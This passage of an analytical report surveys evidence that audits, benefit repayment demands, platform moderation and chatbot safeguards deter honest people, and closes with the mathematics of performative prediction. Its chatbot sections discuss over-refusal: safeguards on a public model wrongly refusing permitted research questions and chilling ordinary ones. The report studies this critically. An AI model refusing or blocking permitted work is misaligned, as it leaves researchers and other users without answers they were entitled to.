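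This result could hide some effect on honest people. Taxpayers who had already supplied all the necessary documents might never have learned of the audit, in which case it could not have upset them. Hebous and colleagues also used the same unaudited comparison group for both outcomes, although they left out the audited year and found similar trends in all the groups before the audits. When they relaxed the assumption about trends, they could not rule out that the audit led cleared taxpayers to claim somewhat more.

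Kasper and Rablen also cite Italian research that found no change after audits that led to no adjustment. The research covered ordinary, non-random audits of self-employed people. The tax authority had made a claim against each of the cleared taxpayers and then withdrawn it as mistaken, so they had more reason than most to feel wronged. For most of them, however, the data covered only one later return.

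On balance, the evidence doesn't support the idea that audits commonly make honest taxpayers less honest. The studies that found lower reports after a clean audit had the most trouble finding a fair comparison group. A small effect is still possible, and because these studies report averages, they could miss a larger one among people whose audits were long or hostile.

### Why laboratory experiments show a drop

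Much of the support for the bomb-crater effect comes from laboratory games in which people report less income after an audit. Kasper and Rablen ran such a game with 273 participants in Vienna to find out why. In each round, participants received an income, chose how much of it to report and paid 25% tax on that amount. In the standard version, everyone faced a 10% chance of an audit, and the researchers reminded them of this every round.

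The share of income that participants reported fell by an average of 13.2 percentage points in the round after an audit. They also lowered their estimate of the audit risk by 4.3 points, although the risk never changed and they could earn money for an accurate estimate. This is good evidence of a bomb-crater effect, in which people think another audit is less likely just after they have had one.

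But much of the drop in reporting came from *censoring*, the limits on how far a report can move. No one can report more than everything or less than nothing, so someone who has just reported everything can only report the same or less in the next round. Suppose ten people report everything and then face an audit. If three of them were going to report only half in the next round anyway, the group's average falls by 15 percentage points, and the audit seems to be the cause.

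To reduce this problem, Kasper and Rablen left out rounds that came just after a participant had either reported everything and been audited or reported nothing and escaped an audit. Without those rounds, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise. In another version of the game, audits fell on the 10% of participants who reported least, and reports rose by 19.2 points after an audit. Leaving out the same kinds of round barely affected that result, because no one who had reported everything was audited. Ordinary tax audits also focus on suspicious returns, which helps explain why they tend to raise later reports while laboratory audits often seem to lower them.

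The corrected figure of 7.3 points can't show how honest people react to an audit, because it leaves out people who had just reported everything. They should be compared with unaudited people who had also reported everything. Kasper and Rablen cite an experiment by Kasper and Alm that allows this comparison. Participants who had reported their full income then reported substantially less, whether or not they had been audited, so the audit was not the cause. Someone who reports everything in one round of a game may also be much less committed to honesty than someone who does so every year.

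### Honest mistakes

Honest people who make mistakes change their behaviour after an audit. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, summarises the results of more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes. The auditors recorded how serious each error was, and Christiansen used these records to separate people who had apparently made innocent mistakes from those who had apparently evaded tax on purpose.

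In the five years after an audit, people whom the auditors judged to have made innocent mistakes paid extra tax worth 340% of what the audit itself had added. If an audit added 1,000 kroner to someone's bill, the government could expect another 3,400 kroner over those years. People judged to be deliberate evaders changed little or not at all. The auditors may have classed some evaders with plausible excuses as honest. Such errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be larger.

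Christiansen calculates that the tax authority could raise 87% more revenue by auditing people likely to have made innocent mistakes rather than the least compliant taxpayers. This would shift audits towards more honest people, which Christiansen recognises might seem unfair. Personal guidance might achieve much of the same effect. In Norway, Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021), in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects*, compared a mail audit with a letter that only encouraged people to recheck their deductions. Both lowered deductions, including in the following year. However, lower deductions are not always more accurate, because a worried taxpayer may drop a valid claim along with a doubtful one.

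Fear of another audit doesn't explain the British results well either. Advani and colleagues found that the effect of an audit on reported pension income was still about 80% of its peak six years later, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared after three. Fear of another audit should make people more careful about every kind of income for about the same length of time. The researchers think the audit mattered because the tax authority learned what the taxpayer really earned. That information stays useful for years if the income is a steady pension, but soon goes out of date if it comes from a business. The estimates for each kind of income are noisy, but the pattern was similar when the researchers looked at people with several kinds of income and compared those kinds within each person.

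### Audits by mail

By 2023, the IRS was conducting about 85% of its audits of individuals by mail. A mail audit costs the agency $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for one in person. Beer and colleagues (2025) compared the two types using data on about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. Around 14,000 of them had a mail audit of their 2014 return, and more than 3,000 had one in person. An audit counted as early if it began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, and otherwise as late.

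| | Early audit | Late audit |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Up about 21% |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year, 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

Only early mail audits lowered reported tax, by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. The researchers found similar patterns for returns from 2010 to 2013. They don't know why timing matters so much. The impersonality of letters can't be the whole explanation, since late mail audits are just as impersonal and raised reported tax. The tax issues that the early and late audits examined didn't explain the difference either. The fall in reported tax after early mail audits came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and from those earning more than $70,000.

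These results don't separate people who passed from people who failed, so they don't show that honest taxpayers began to report less. Many recipients may not have thought of the letter as an audit. Beer and colleagues cite a survey of people the IRS had audited, in which most of those with a mail audit said they had not had one. They also report that 40% of recipients don't respond to the letters, and any who didn't read them are unlikely to have learned the rules from them.

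The shift to mail audits is relevant to AI because they are easier to automate. Beer and colleagues think tight budgets, digital technology and AI all probably contributed to the shift. A tax authority that used AI to send many more early letters might collect more in corrections but slightly reduce what people report afterwards. It would need to compare later returns to find out.

### Workers who stop claiming a tax credit

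A claimant who finds a check too difficult can stop claiming. In the formula for deciding whether to apply, a bad experience can raise both the expected burden of a claim and the expected chance of being wrongly refused.

The earned income tax credit (EITC) is an American benefit that tops up the earnings of low-income workers. They claim it on their tax returns, under rules that take up 38 pages. The rules about children are especially hard to apply when several generations share a home or a child lives in more than one household. The IRS has estimated that between 43% and 50% of claimants claim too much.

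The IRS used to check about 500,000 EITC claims a year by mail, though the number has fallen since. It asks for documents, such as proof that a child qualifies, and disallows the credit if the documents don't arrive or aren't good enough. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) found that many claimants lost the credit because they didn't respond or didn't send enough. The IRS had not necessarily established that they were ineligible, so some may have been wrongly refused.

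Computers flag suspicious returns and give them a risk score, but the IRS's choice of which ones to audit also depends partly on chance. Guyton and colleagues could therefore compare audited claimants with unaudited claimants who had similar scores. The comparison group matters because people often start and stop claiming the credit. In an earlier study of people who claimed it at least once in seven years, 30% claimed it only once.

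In the years after an audit, audited claimants were less likely than the comparison group to claim the credit or to file a tax return at all. Other taxpayers were more likely to claim the children the audited person had listed. For example, if a child lives with her mother and grandmother, the grandmother may claim her after the IRS has turned down the mother. The credit may be going to the right person for the first time, or the family may have switched claimants to avoid another check.

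It is hard to say how many of the people who stopped claiming were eligible. The returns in the study were among the riskiest 6% of EITC claims, so many of these people had probably claimed something they shouldn't have. But failing to answer a letter doesn't prove fraud. Guyton and colleagues cite studies by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's internal watchdog for taxpayers, which indicate that many people may not know they are under audit or understand which documents to send. The researchers conclude that they generally can't distinguish fraud from confusion in their data.

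Random audits give a better picture of ordinary claimants. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of IRS Audits on EITC Claimants*, found that within four years a random audit lowered a person's chance of claiming the credit by more than 6 percentage points. Audited claimants also reported more income and changed how many dependants they listed, either of which could end their entitlement.

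For every 100 claimants audited, about 6 fewer claimed the credit than would have without the audit. Since nearly half of claimants claim too much, all 6 could be people who learned that they didn't qualify. They could also include eligible people who found the audit too unpleasant to risk another. To tell these groups apart, a researcher would have to work out who still qualified in the later years, including people who no longer filed a return. The results may not apply to mail audits, because random audits usually involve phone calls or meetings in which the auditor and the taxpayer work out the correct tax together.

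### Dutch families and demands for repayment

A benefit check can also end in a demand to pay money back. The Dutch government pays some benefits in advance, based on a family's estimated income, and settles the difference once it knows the actual income. A parent who earns more than she expected may have to repay part of the benefit even if she reported everything honestly.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. They often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit or more because of a small error or a missing document. The tax authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to pick out new ones for officials to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The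 government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model influenced whose applications officials checked, but officials made the repayment demands, and a harsh reading of the law made the sums so large. Some investigations began with suspicions about a childcare agency rather than a risk score. A more accurate model would have spared some families a check, but a family it selected could still have faced ruin over a missing receipt.

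Simonse (2024) notes in *Financial stress by design* that tens of thousands of people received unjust demands in the Dutch scandal and in Australia's similar Robodebt scandal, and that victims still had financial hardship, anxiety and depression years later. In an interview study in two Dutch cities, low-income families gave past repayment demands as their main reason for avoiding benefits. Policymakers and frontline officials in six municipalities told other researchers that households often didn't apply again after having to repay.

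These interviews are good evidence that the fear exists, but they can't show how many families it deters. Many people fail to claim benefits for other reasons. Simonse cites a British study in which 30% of those entitled to Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, did not claim it.

Simonse and colleagues used a simulated household to measure what people do after a demand for repayment. In the first experiment, 193 British participants managed a budget over six imaginary months. Each month they earned £1,525, spent £2,010 and received a benefit to cover the gap. Some then had to repay £1,500, but they had received larger payments earlier, so they ended up with the same balance as comparable participants who repaid nothing.

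When the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to keep receiving the benefit, 35% of those who had repaid said no, compared with 6% of the others. Refusing made little financial sense. Even after the repayment, participants had gained at least £2,640 in imaginary money from the benefit over the six months. Anyone who refused it would also lose a real £1 bonus, because they could not finish with a positive balance.

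A second experiment with 279 participants tested whether any large bill would have the same effect. Of those who had to repay the benefit, 31% gave it up, compared with 9% of those who had no unexpected cost and 4% of those who received a garage bill of the same size. The repayment therefore put people off the benefit for reasons other than the loss of money.

This is clear evidence that a demand for repayment can make eligible people withdraw, because everyone in the game was entitled to the benefit. The effect could be much larger or smaller in real life. A family that needs the money for rent has much more reason to keep claiming than an online participant with £1 at stake, but nobody in the experiment faced an accusation of fraud or years of debt. Simonse knew of no earlier quantitative study of whether demands for repayment reduce later claims, so the number of eligible Dutch families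 who stopped claiming out of fear is still unknown.

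## Posts and questions that people hold back

Someone who decides against posting a remark usually loses very little, whereas a family that stops claiming a benefit loses money every month. Even a small risk can therefore stop someone from posting. Suppose a post is worth 2 to its writer, takes no further effort to publish because it is already typed, and could lose the writer an account worth 100. By the formula for deciding whether to apply, the writer will publish only if they think the chance of losing the account is below 2/102, or about 2%.

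Much of a post's value goes to other people. Suppose a patient's description of a drug's side effects is worth 2 to her and 1 to each of 500 readers. Deleting the draft loses 502 in total value, but she weighs only her own 2 against the risk to her account.

Penalties also tend to grow. On Facebook, a first deleted comment brings a warning, and another soon afterwards can bring a day's suspension. If the writer in the first example counts a warning as a loss of only 3, they will accept a 40% risk of one. So they may write freely until the first warning and then become very cautious, although the rule hasn't changed. Vague rules make people more cautious still, for the reasons Calfee and Craswell gave. Facebook acknowledges in its policy on violence that people often make threats they don't mean, but a user can't be sure how a classifier will label "I'll kill him if he's late again".

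Posts and questions that people hold back are also harder to study than missing prescriptions. Alpert and Sun could look for patients who met an insurer's criteria and went without the drug, but there is no similar record of people who wanted to post or ask something and didn't.

### Fear and conformity

American courts developed the idea of a chilling effect in the 1950s and 1960s, in cases about anti-communist measures. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave the classic legal account, in which people give up lawful speech because they fear punishment and don't trust the legal process to clear them. This account is close to the formula, with punishment as the loss and a court's mistake as the false refusal.

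Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compares this with the account of the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who includes other fears. Someone may avoid a lawful web page because they fear that the government might label them a deviant or that a record of the visit might leak.

Penney later proposed a different explanation, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021) summarises. When people are unsure how to behave, they follow what they take to be the social norm. Sometimes they say nothing, but more often they say something more conventional. Levy, in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, finds the argument persuasive and thinks it opens up new research questions.

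If people hold back because they fear punishment, a smaller penalty should bring speech back, but if they hold back to conform, it may do little as long as they still expect disapproval. The two accounts also imply different measurements. Suppose a user would have written 100 frank posts in a year, but drops 5 and tones down another 30. A count of posts would show a 5% fall and miss the 30 toned-down posts, which on Penney's account are the larger part of the effect.

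One person can respond in both ways, since a user who fears a ban may look at other people's posts to judge what is safe. Conformity can also help, as when a newcomer copies a forum's polite tone and writes better comments.

Many scholars have doubted that anyone could measure chilling effects. Schauer called the theory's assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable", and Solove pointed out that nobody can know for certain what people would otherwise have said. Surveys only partly solve this problem. In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of American writers said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. But Penney notes that people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows. He therefore looked for a record of behaviour instead.

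### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He used a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords to find 48 matching articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

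Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks than before. Comparing averages can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney also used an *interrupted time series*. This method fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines at the event and any change in slope. Penney found an immediate drop of over 30%.

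The article on Hamas distorted the figures. It drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza, compared with an average of about 72,000 in other months. Without it, the drop in June 2013 was just under 25%, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The trend did not clearly change when the article was included.

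Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% in June 2013. Subtracting that leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. Penney then compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 25–26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 7% or 19%, depending on the method |
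| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |

Only the first drop was statistically significant, and Penney concludes that the leaks had no substantial effect on the other groups. But an estimate of 19% that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of no effect. The gap between the terrorism articles and the others could be as small as 7 percentage points or as large as 24.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the study's care but points out that it counted only views from desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, so desktop views could fall without anyone being deterred. This makes the long-term decline less convincing as evidence of deterrence, especially when compared with the rising total for English Wikipedia, which Penney says covered all platforms. But a gradual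 move to phones can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

News is another possible cause. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, and if it led people to read articles about terrorism that spring, views would have fallen by summer even without the leaks. The Hamas page shows how strongly events can affect such articles.

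The study probably detected some deterrence, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that Penney still describes the drop as both short-term and long-term, though his data end 14 months after the leaks.

Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so every reader who stayed away for fear of surveillance gave up something they were allowed to do. That makes the study clearer evidence of lost lawful activity than research on posts, which may break a rule. Nobody blocked the articles or punished people for reading them, so any deterrence came from the sense of being watched. Penney thinks this fits Solove's account better than Schauer's. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely),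 they averaged 2.62, slightly below the midpoint. If Wikipedia's readers felt the same way, a minority would probably stay away and most would carry on.

### Twitter users after a copyright takedown

Under an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a platform a notice asking it to remove a post. Companies now use software to send these notices in huge numbers. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) studied what users do after receiving one. They used notices from January and February 2020 in Lumen, a database of takedown notices, to identify 9,818 Twitter accounts, and collected more than 5 million of their public tweets.

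Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) reports that the accounts tweeted 3.2% less after a notice. Their number of tweets had been increasing daily before the notice and declined afterwards.

This study did not analyse what the tweets said, so it can't show whether the three missing tweets would have broken the rules. They might have been pirated football clips, lawful parodies or everyday remarks. If they were all pirated clips, the notices served the law's purpose. The count also can't show whether users toned down other tweets, as Penney's later theory predicts.

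It is also unclear how much of the fall the notices caused. People are more likely to attract a notice when they are tweeting more than usual, so their tweeting would tend to fall back afterwards even if the notice didn't worry them. An interrupted time series can't fully separate this effect from deterrence, and another study shows how misleading the effect can be.

### Removals at ChangeMyView

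*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Its human volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018 for offences such as rudeness or not challenging the original post. Users typically face a ban after three removals.

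In an interrupted time series, people whose comments were removed went on to break fewer rules, swear less, comment more often and change more minds. Removal may not have caused these changes, because people often write a bad comment when they are angriest and would have calmed down anyway.

The researchers used the moderators' delay to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of anger. In about 40% of cases a comment stayed up for more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. Suppose Ann and Bob each post a rude comment at noon. A moderator removes Ann's at 2 p.m. and Bob's at 3 p.m. If both comment again at 1.30 and 2.30, only Ann's 2.30 comment comes after a removal. Any change in her behaviour beyond the change in Bob's is probably due to the removal, since both have had the same time to cool off.

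With this method, removal still reduced rule-breaking in the user's next comment, but the other improvements were no longer clearly due to the removal. The simpler method would have greatly overstated the benefits of moderation. It could also overstate how much a takedown discourages users.

For people who stay, the study can partly separate the two kinds of loss, because it measures both how they write and how often their comments break the rules. It found no clear sign that removal made their comments shorter or less persuasive. But it could not test whether removal made them comment less often, and it looked at only one comment before removal and one after.

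The study also leaves out people who left the forum. Users whose comments had been removed left somewhat more often than others, and Srinivasan and colleagues can't say whether those users would have been useful members or troublemakers. The study doesn't examine honest users whose comments were wrongly removed either, because it assumes that every removed comment broke a rule. Someone wrongly accused of rudeness may react differently from someone who knows they were rude.

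### Comments that Facebook deletes

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) comes closest to measuring both kinds of loss, and it studies an automated gatekeeper. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. The data covered 412 million comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022.

A classifier scores how likely each comment is to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, so people see them only if they choose to view all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them.

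Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost alike, so comparing their writers is nearly as good as an experiment. The score does not always determine whether a comment is deleted, because users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems can leave a high-scoring one up. The researchers therefore divide the change in later comments by the change in the chance of deletion. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and people just above it go on to write 2 fewer comments on average, then deletion itself reduces later comments by 2/0.5, or 4.

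The main results concern users with no recent violations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change after a deletion | Over 7 days | Over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and posts written | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −1.99 (−10.12 to +6.14) |
| Comments that Facebook hid or deleted | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

In the first week, users wrote 4.55 fewer comments and posts. Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about 0.12 of those 4.55 and left the other 97% up. If everything Facebook would have left up was permitted, deletion suppressed 38 permitted comments for every one that broke the rules.

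People wrote less after a deletion, and they also became more careful about what they wrote. Users just below the threshold wrote on average about 13 comments and posts that week, of which Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 (1.8%). Subtracting the effects of deletion leaves about 8.5, of which 0.11 (1.3%) were hidden or deleted. Writing therefore fell by about a third, while detected rule-breaking fell by about half.

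Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users soon went back to commenting as much as before while continuing to break fewer rules. The evidence that they kept breaking fewer rules is good. It is less certain that commenting recovered, because the 28-day result is compatible with anything from 10 fewer comments to 6 more and covers only about 60,000 users, compared with 162,000 for the first week. The loss of permitted speech may have been temporary, or the longer study may have been too imprecise to detect a lasting one.

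All these figures also depend on Facebook's judgement of what breaks the rules. Some comments that stayed up were probably real threats that nobody caught, and some that Facebook deleted were probably jokes. If a user began to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed, that would count as better behaviour in the study.

Hiding comments had no clear effect on their writers. One likely reason is that many didn't notice, since writers get a warning only when a comment is deleted. But hiding also applies to comments with lower scores, whose writers may differ, so comparing hiding with deletion doesn't prove that the warning made the difference.

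Deleting a comment also led other people in the same thread to post less. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, everyone except the original writer posted about 7.4 fewer comments between them afterwards, of which Facebook would have hidden or deleted 0.9. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because Facebook doesn't show other users that it has deleted a comment. These users probably had less to argue about. A fall in permitted speech after moderation is therefore not always a chilling effect, because some people never see the remark they would have replied to.

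### Coded words for permitted topics

Some people keep posting but change their words. *Algospeak* is coded language, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex", that users adopt because they expect a filter to penalise the ordinary term. People who spread forbidden material may use it to escape moderation, but so may people whose topics the rules allow, such as a nurse explaining contraception or a charity worker discussing suicide prevention.

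Neither theory fits algospeak well. The nurse fears a penalty, as Schauer would expect, but she still says what she meant to say and conforms only in her choice of words. A count of posts would show no change. Readers bear some of the harm, because someone who searches for the ordinary word may not find her advice, and a newcomer may not understand it.

A creator who uses a code word shows what she believes about the filter, and she may be wrong. Suppose one video in five gets few views whatever words it contains. A creator who says "suicide" in five videos has a 67% chance that at least one of them gets few views, and she may blame the word. If she then says "unalive" in every video, she never finds out whether the ordinary word was safe. Other creators copy her, and the code word spreads even if the filter doesn't penalize the ordinary one.

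Creators often know little about the systems that can restrict their work. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarises a large survey of people who make fan works, such as videos based on films. About 75% were not familiar with the DMCA, and even those who were could not describe it properly. Most still saw the law, or YouTube's automated copyright system Content ID, as an obstacle to their creativity and legal rights. The researchers attributed this partly to how opaque both systems are. The survey is good evidence that creators feel restricted, but it can't show how often Content ID blocks lawful work. Measuring that would require examining the blocked works, or uploading works that differ only in the feature creators worry about.

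In one well-documented case, users were reacting to a real restriction. Instagram banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders, so searches for them returned nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Chancellor and colleagues, which found that users invented variant tags and used them more than the originals. Posts with the new tags contained more distressing material about self-harm and self-loathing. This shows that a ban on words can change the words people use without reducing the activity. The finding is weaker evidence about honest users, because Instagram meant to suppress this material. People writing about recovery from an eating disorder might have changed tags for the same reason, but the finding doesn't separate them from people promoting the illness.

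### Questions to a chatbot

A question to a chatbot has no audience, and the asker gets most of the benefit. Asking takes seconds. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the asker loses almost nothing, and the formula predicts that people will ask even when they expect the chatbot to decline. Suppose an answer is worth 5 and the effort of typing the question is a loss of 0.1. If a refusal does no further harm, people will ask unless they think the chance of one is above 98%. If a refusal also brings a ban or a report to the police, with a loss of 500, they will ask only if they think the chance is below about 1%.

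Monitoring may deter more honest questions than refusals do, even if the company rarely acts on what it sees. A person who fears being reported may not ask about a relative's overdose or a suspicious package, although the company would have answered.

Among the behavioural studies, Wikipedia reading is the closest parallel to chatbot use, because in both cases people look for information alone and may worry about who keeps the record. Penney also cites research by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the Snowden leaks. Neither study measured the effect on chatbot use, which could be larger, because people often tell chatbots about their own lives, or smaller, because users may think of a conversation as private.

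Surveys have the weakness that Penney identified. If a third of users say they would ask a chatbot less after hearing that its maker reports dangerous conversations, far fewer may do so. Case reports can show that someone held back a harmless question, but not how common this is. Counting conversations before and after a company announces a new policy would be better, but part of any fall would still come from people planning crimes, and part could come from people who took the same question to another chatbot.

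### Researchers who need restricted answers

A security researcher looking for flaws in a company's software may ask a chatbot the same questions as a criminal, and a biologist studying a dangerous virus may ask the same questions as a terrorist. The chatbot has only the request to judge by, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. One solution is to check the person or organisation in advance instead of judging each question separately.

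Anthropic offers one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Claude Mythos 5 has the same base model but drops some of those restrictions for a small group of partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in the September update, Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

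A refusal by Fable is false if the safeguards block a request that Anthropic's rule for the public model allows, such as a vaccine researcher's ordinary question about laboratory technique. If the rule excludes a certain kind of biology question, refusing to answer one is not a false refusal, even though the researcher is honest and the answer may be very valuable. A chilling effect occurs if, after a few refusals, the researcher also stops asking ordinary questions that the rule allows.

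The researcher can seek vetted access, use another company's model or drop the work. Applying for access takes the same effort however many questions follow, so it makes more sense for those who will ask many. Suppose an application takes 40 hours. That is 2.4 minutes per question for a laboratory that will ask 1,000 restricted questions, but two hours per question for a researcher with 20, who may well give up. Independent researchers and students may also have no organisation to apply through.

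A researcher may lose little by switching to a rival's model if it is nearly as good and answers the question. Anthropic then loses a customer because of its safeguard, but the research is unaffected. If every company with a capable model restricts the same subject, the researcher has to find the answer without AI, which may be slower, or choose another project.

Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the June version of Fable also automatically redirected certain sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model's answer may be good enough for the researcher, or it may lack what made the newer model useful.

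It is unclear how many security and biology researchers take each of these courses. Anthropic can count the partners it approves for Mythos and the requests it redirects. But a researcher who abandons a project and one who takes it to another company both stop asking, so they look the same in Anthropic's records.

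## How a deployed gatekeeper changes its own data

Operators of AI gatekeepers usually retrain their models on recent records. By then, people have withdrawn, rerouted or reworded some requests because of the earlier model, so each new model learns partly from the effects of the last one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses this feedback mathematically.

### Data that depend on the model

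Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. An engineer looks for the parameters θ, the numbers that define a model, with the lowest average *loss* on that distribution. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Assuming a fixed distribution suits weather forecasting, because a forecast doesn't change the rain. But if a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges more interest, the extra interest makes default more likely.

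Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once someone deploys the model θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ),

where *z* is a single case and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it causes, so retraining just produces the same model again. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with every candidate judged on the data that it would cause itself.

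Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which is easier to picture as a loan. Let *X* be +1 for applicants with a steady income and −1 for those with an irregular one, with equal numbers of each. An applicant repays with probability

1/2 + μ*X* + εθ*X*,

and the model predicts 1/2 + θ*X*. Here μ is the difference that income makes by itself, and ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect, for instance through the interest rate. The loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

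With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, 70% of the steady earners and 30% of the others repay before any model influences interest rates, so the first model has θ = 0.2. Once the lender uses it, the repayment rates move to 75% and 25%. Retraining then gives θ = 0.25, the next round gives 0.2625, and the values settle at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. This final model is stable because 76.7% of steady earners repay, as it predicts. Its loss is about 0.179.

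The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4 and a loss of 0.170, although its predictions are wrong. It predicts that 90% of steady earners will repay, and only 80% do. That error adds 0.01 to the loss. But outcomes that split 80 to 20 are easier to predict than those that split 76.7 to 23.3, so the loss from chance falls from 0.179 to 0.160.

Half of all applicants repay under either model, so borrowers as a whole gain nothing from the optimal one. Repayment among people with irregular incomes drops from 23.3% to 20%. The optimal model has a lower loss because it widens the gap between the two groups' repayment rates, which makes people more predictable.

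In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to lower the loss. *Learning* means fitting current data better, and *steering* means changing people's behaviour so that it is easier to predict. In the loan example, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.197 on the records the stable model produces. A lender who tested the optimal model on those records would reject it, because its advantage appears only after borrowers respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the operator sees never give a reason to change the model.

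### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The proof measures this by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. γ describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. When γ is large, a small change in the data can't shift the best model far. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes.

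Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.25, each round removes at least three quarters of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model is close to an optimal one if the response is weak and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data.

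Retraining may never settle if people respond abruptly. Suppose an insurer investigates every claim of a certain type whenever its model predicts that at least half are fraudulent. Fraudsters notice and stop, so the retrained model predicts no fraud and the insurer stops investigating. Then all the claims are fraudulent, and the next model predicts 100% fraud. The predictions alternate between 0% and 100% forever. This example is extreme, but it has the same mathematics as one of the paper's counterexamples.

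Real applicants probably fall between the two examples. Each person either applies or doesn't, but people accept different levels of risk, so a slightly stricter gatekeeper may deter only a few. A news story about wrongful refusals could still drive many away at once.

Even when retraining settles, the resulting model can be the worst possible one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a model can have the highest performative risk of any model even if it is *calibrated* in every group one might check, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur in each group.

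A hypothetical lender shows how a score can change the outcome it predicts. The lender gives every borrower the same score for their chance of repaying, and uses it to set the interest rate. At a score of 50%, the rate is moderate and half the borrowers repay. At any higher score the rate is low and everyone repays, while at any lower score the rate is ruinous and nobody does. Scores of 0%, 50% and 100% each match the share of borrowers who then repay, but 50% has the worst possible squared-error loss, 0.25, and the other two have a loss of zero. The lender can't use accuracy to choose between 0% and 100%, even though a score of 0% ruins every borrower.

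### How withdrawal, rewording and refusal enter the data

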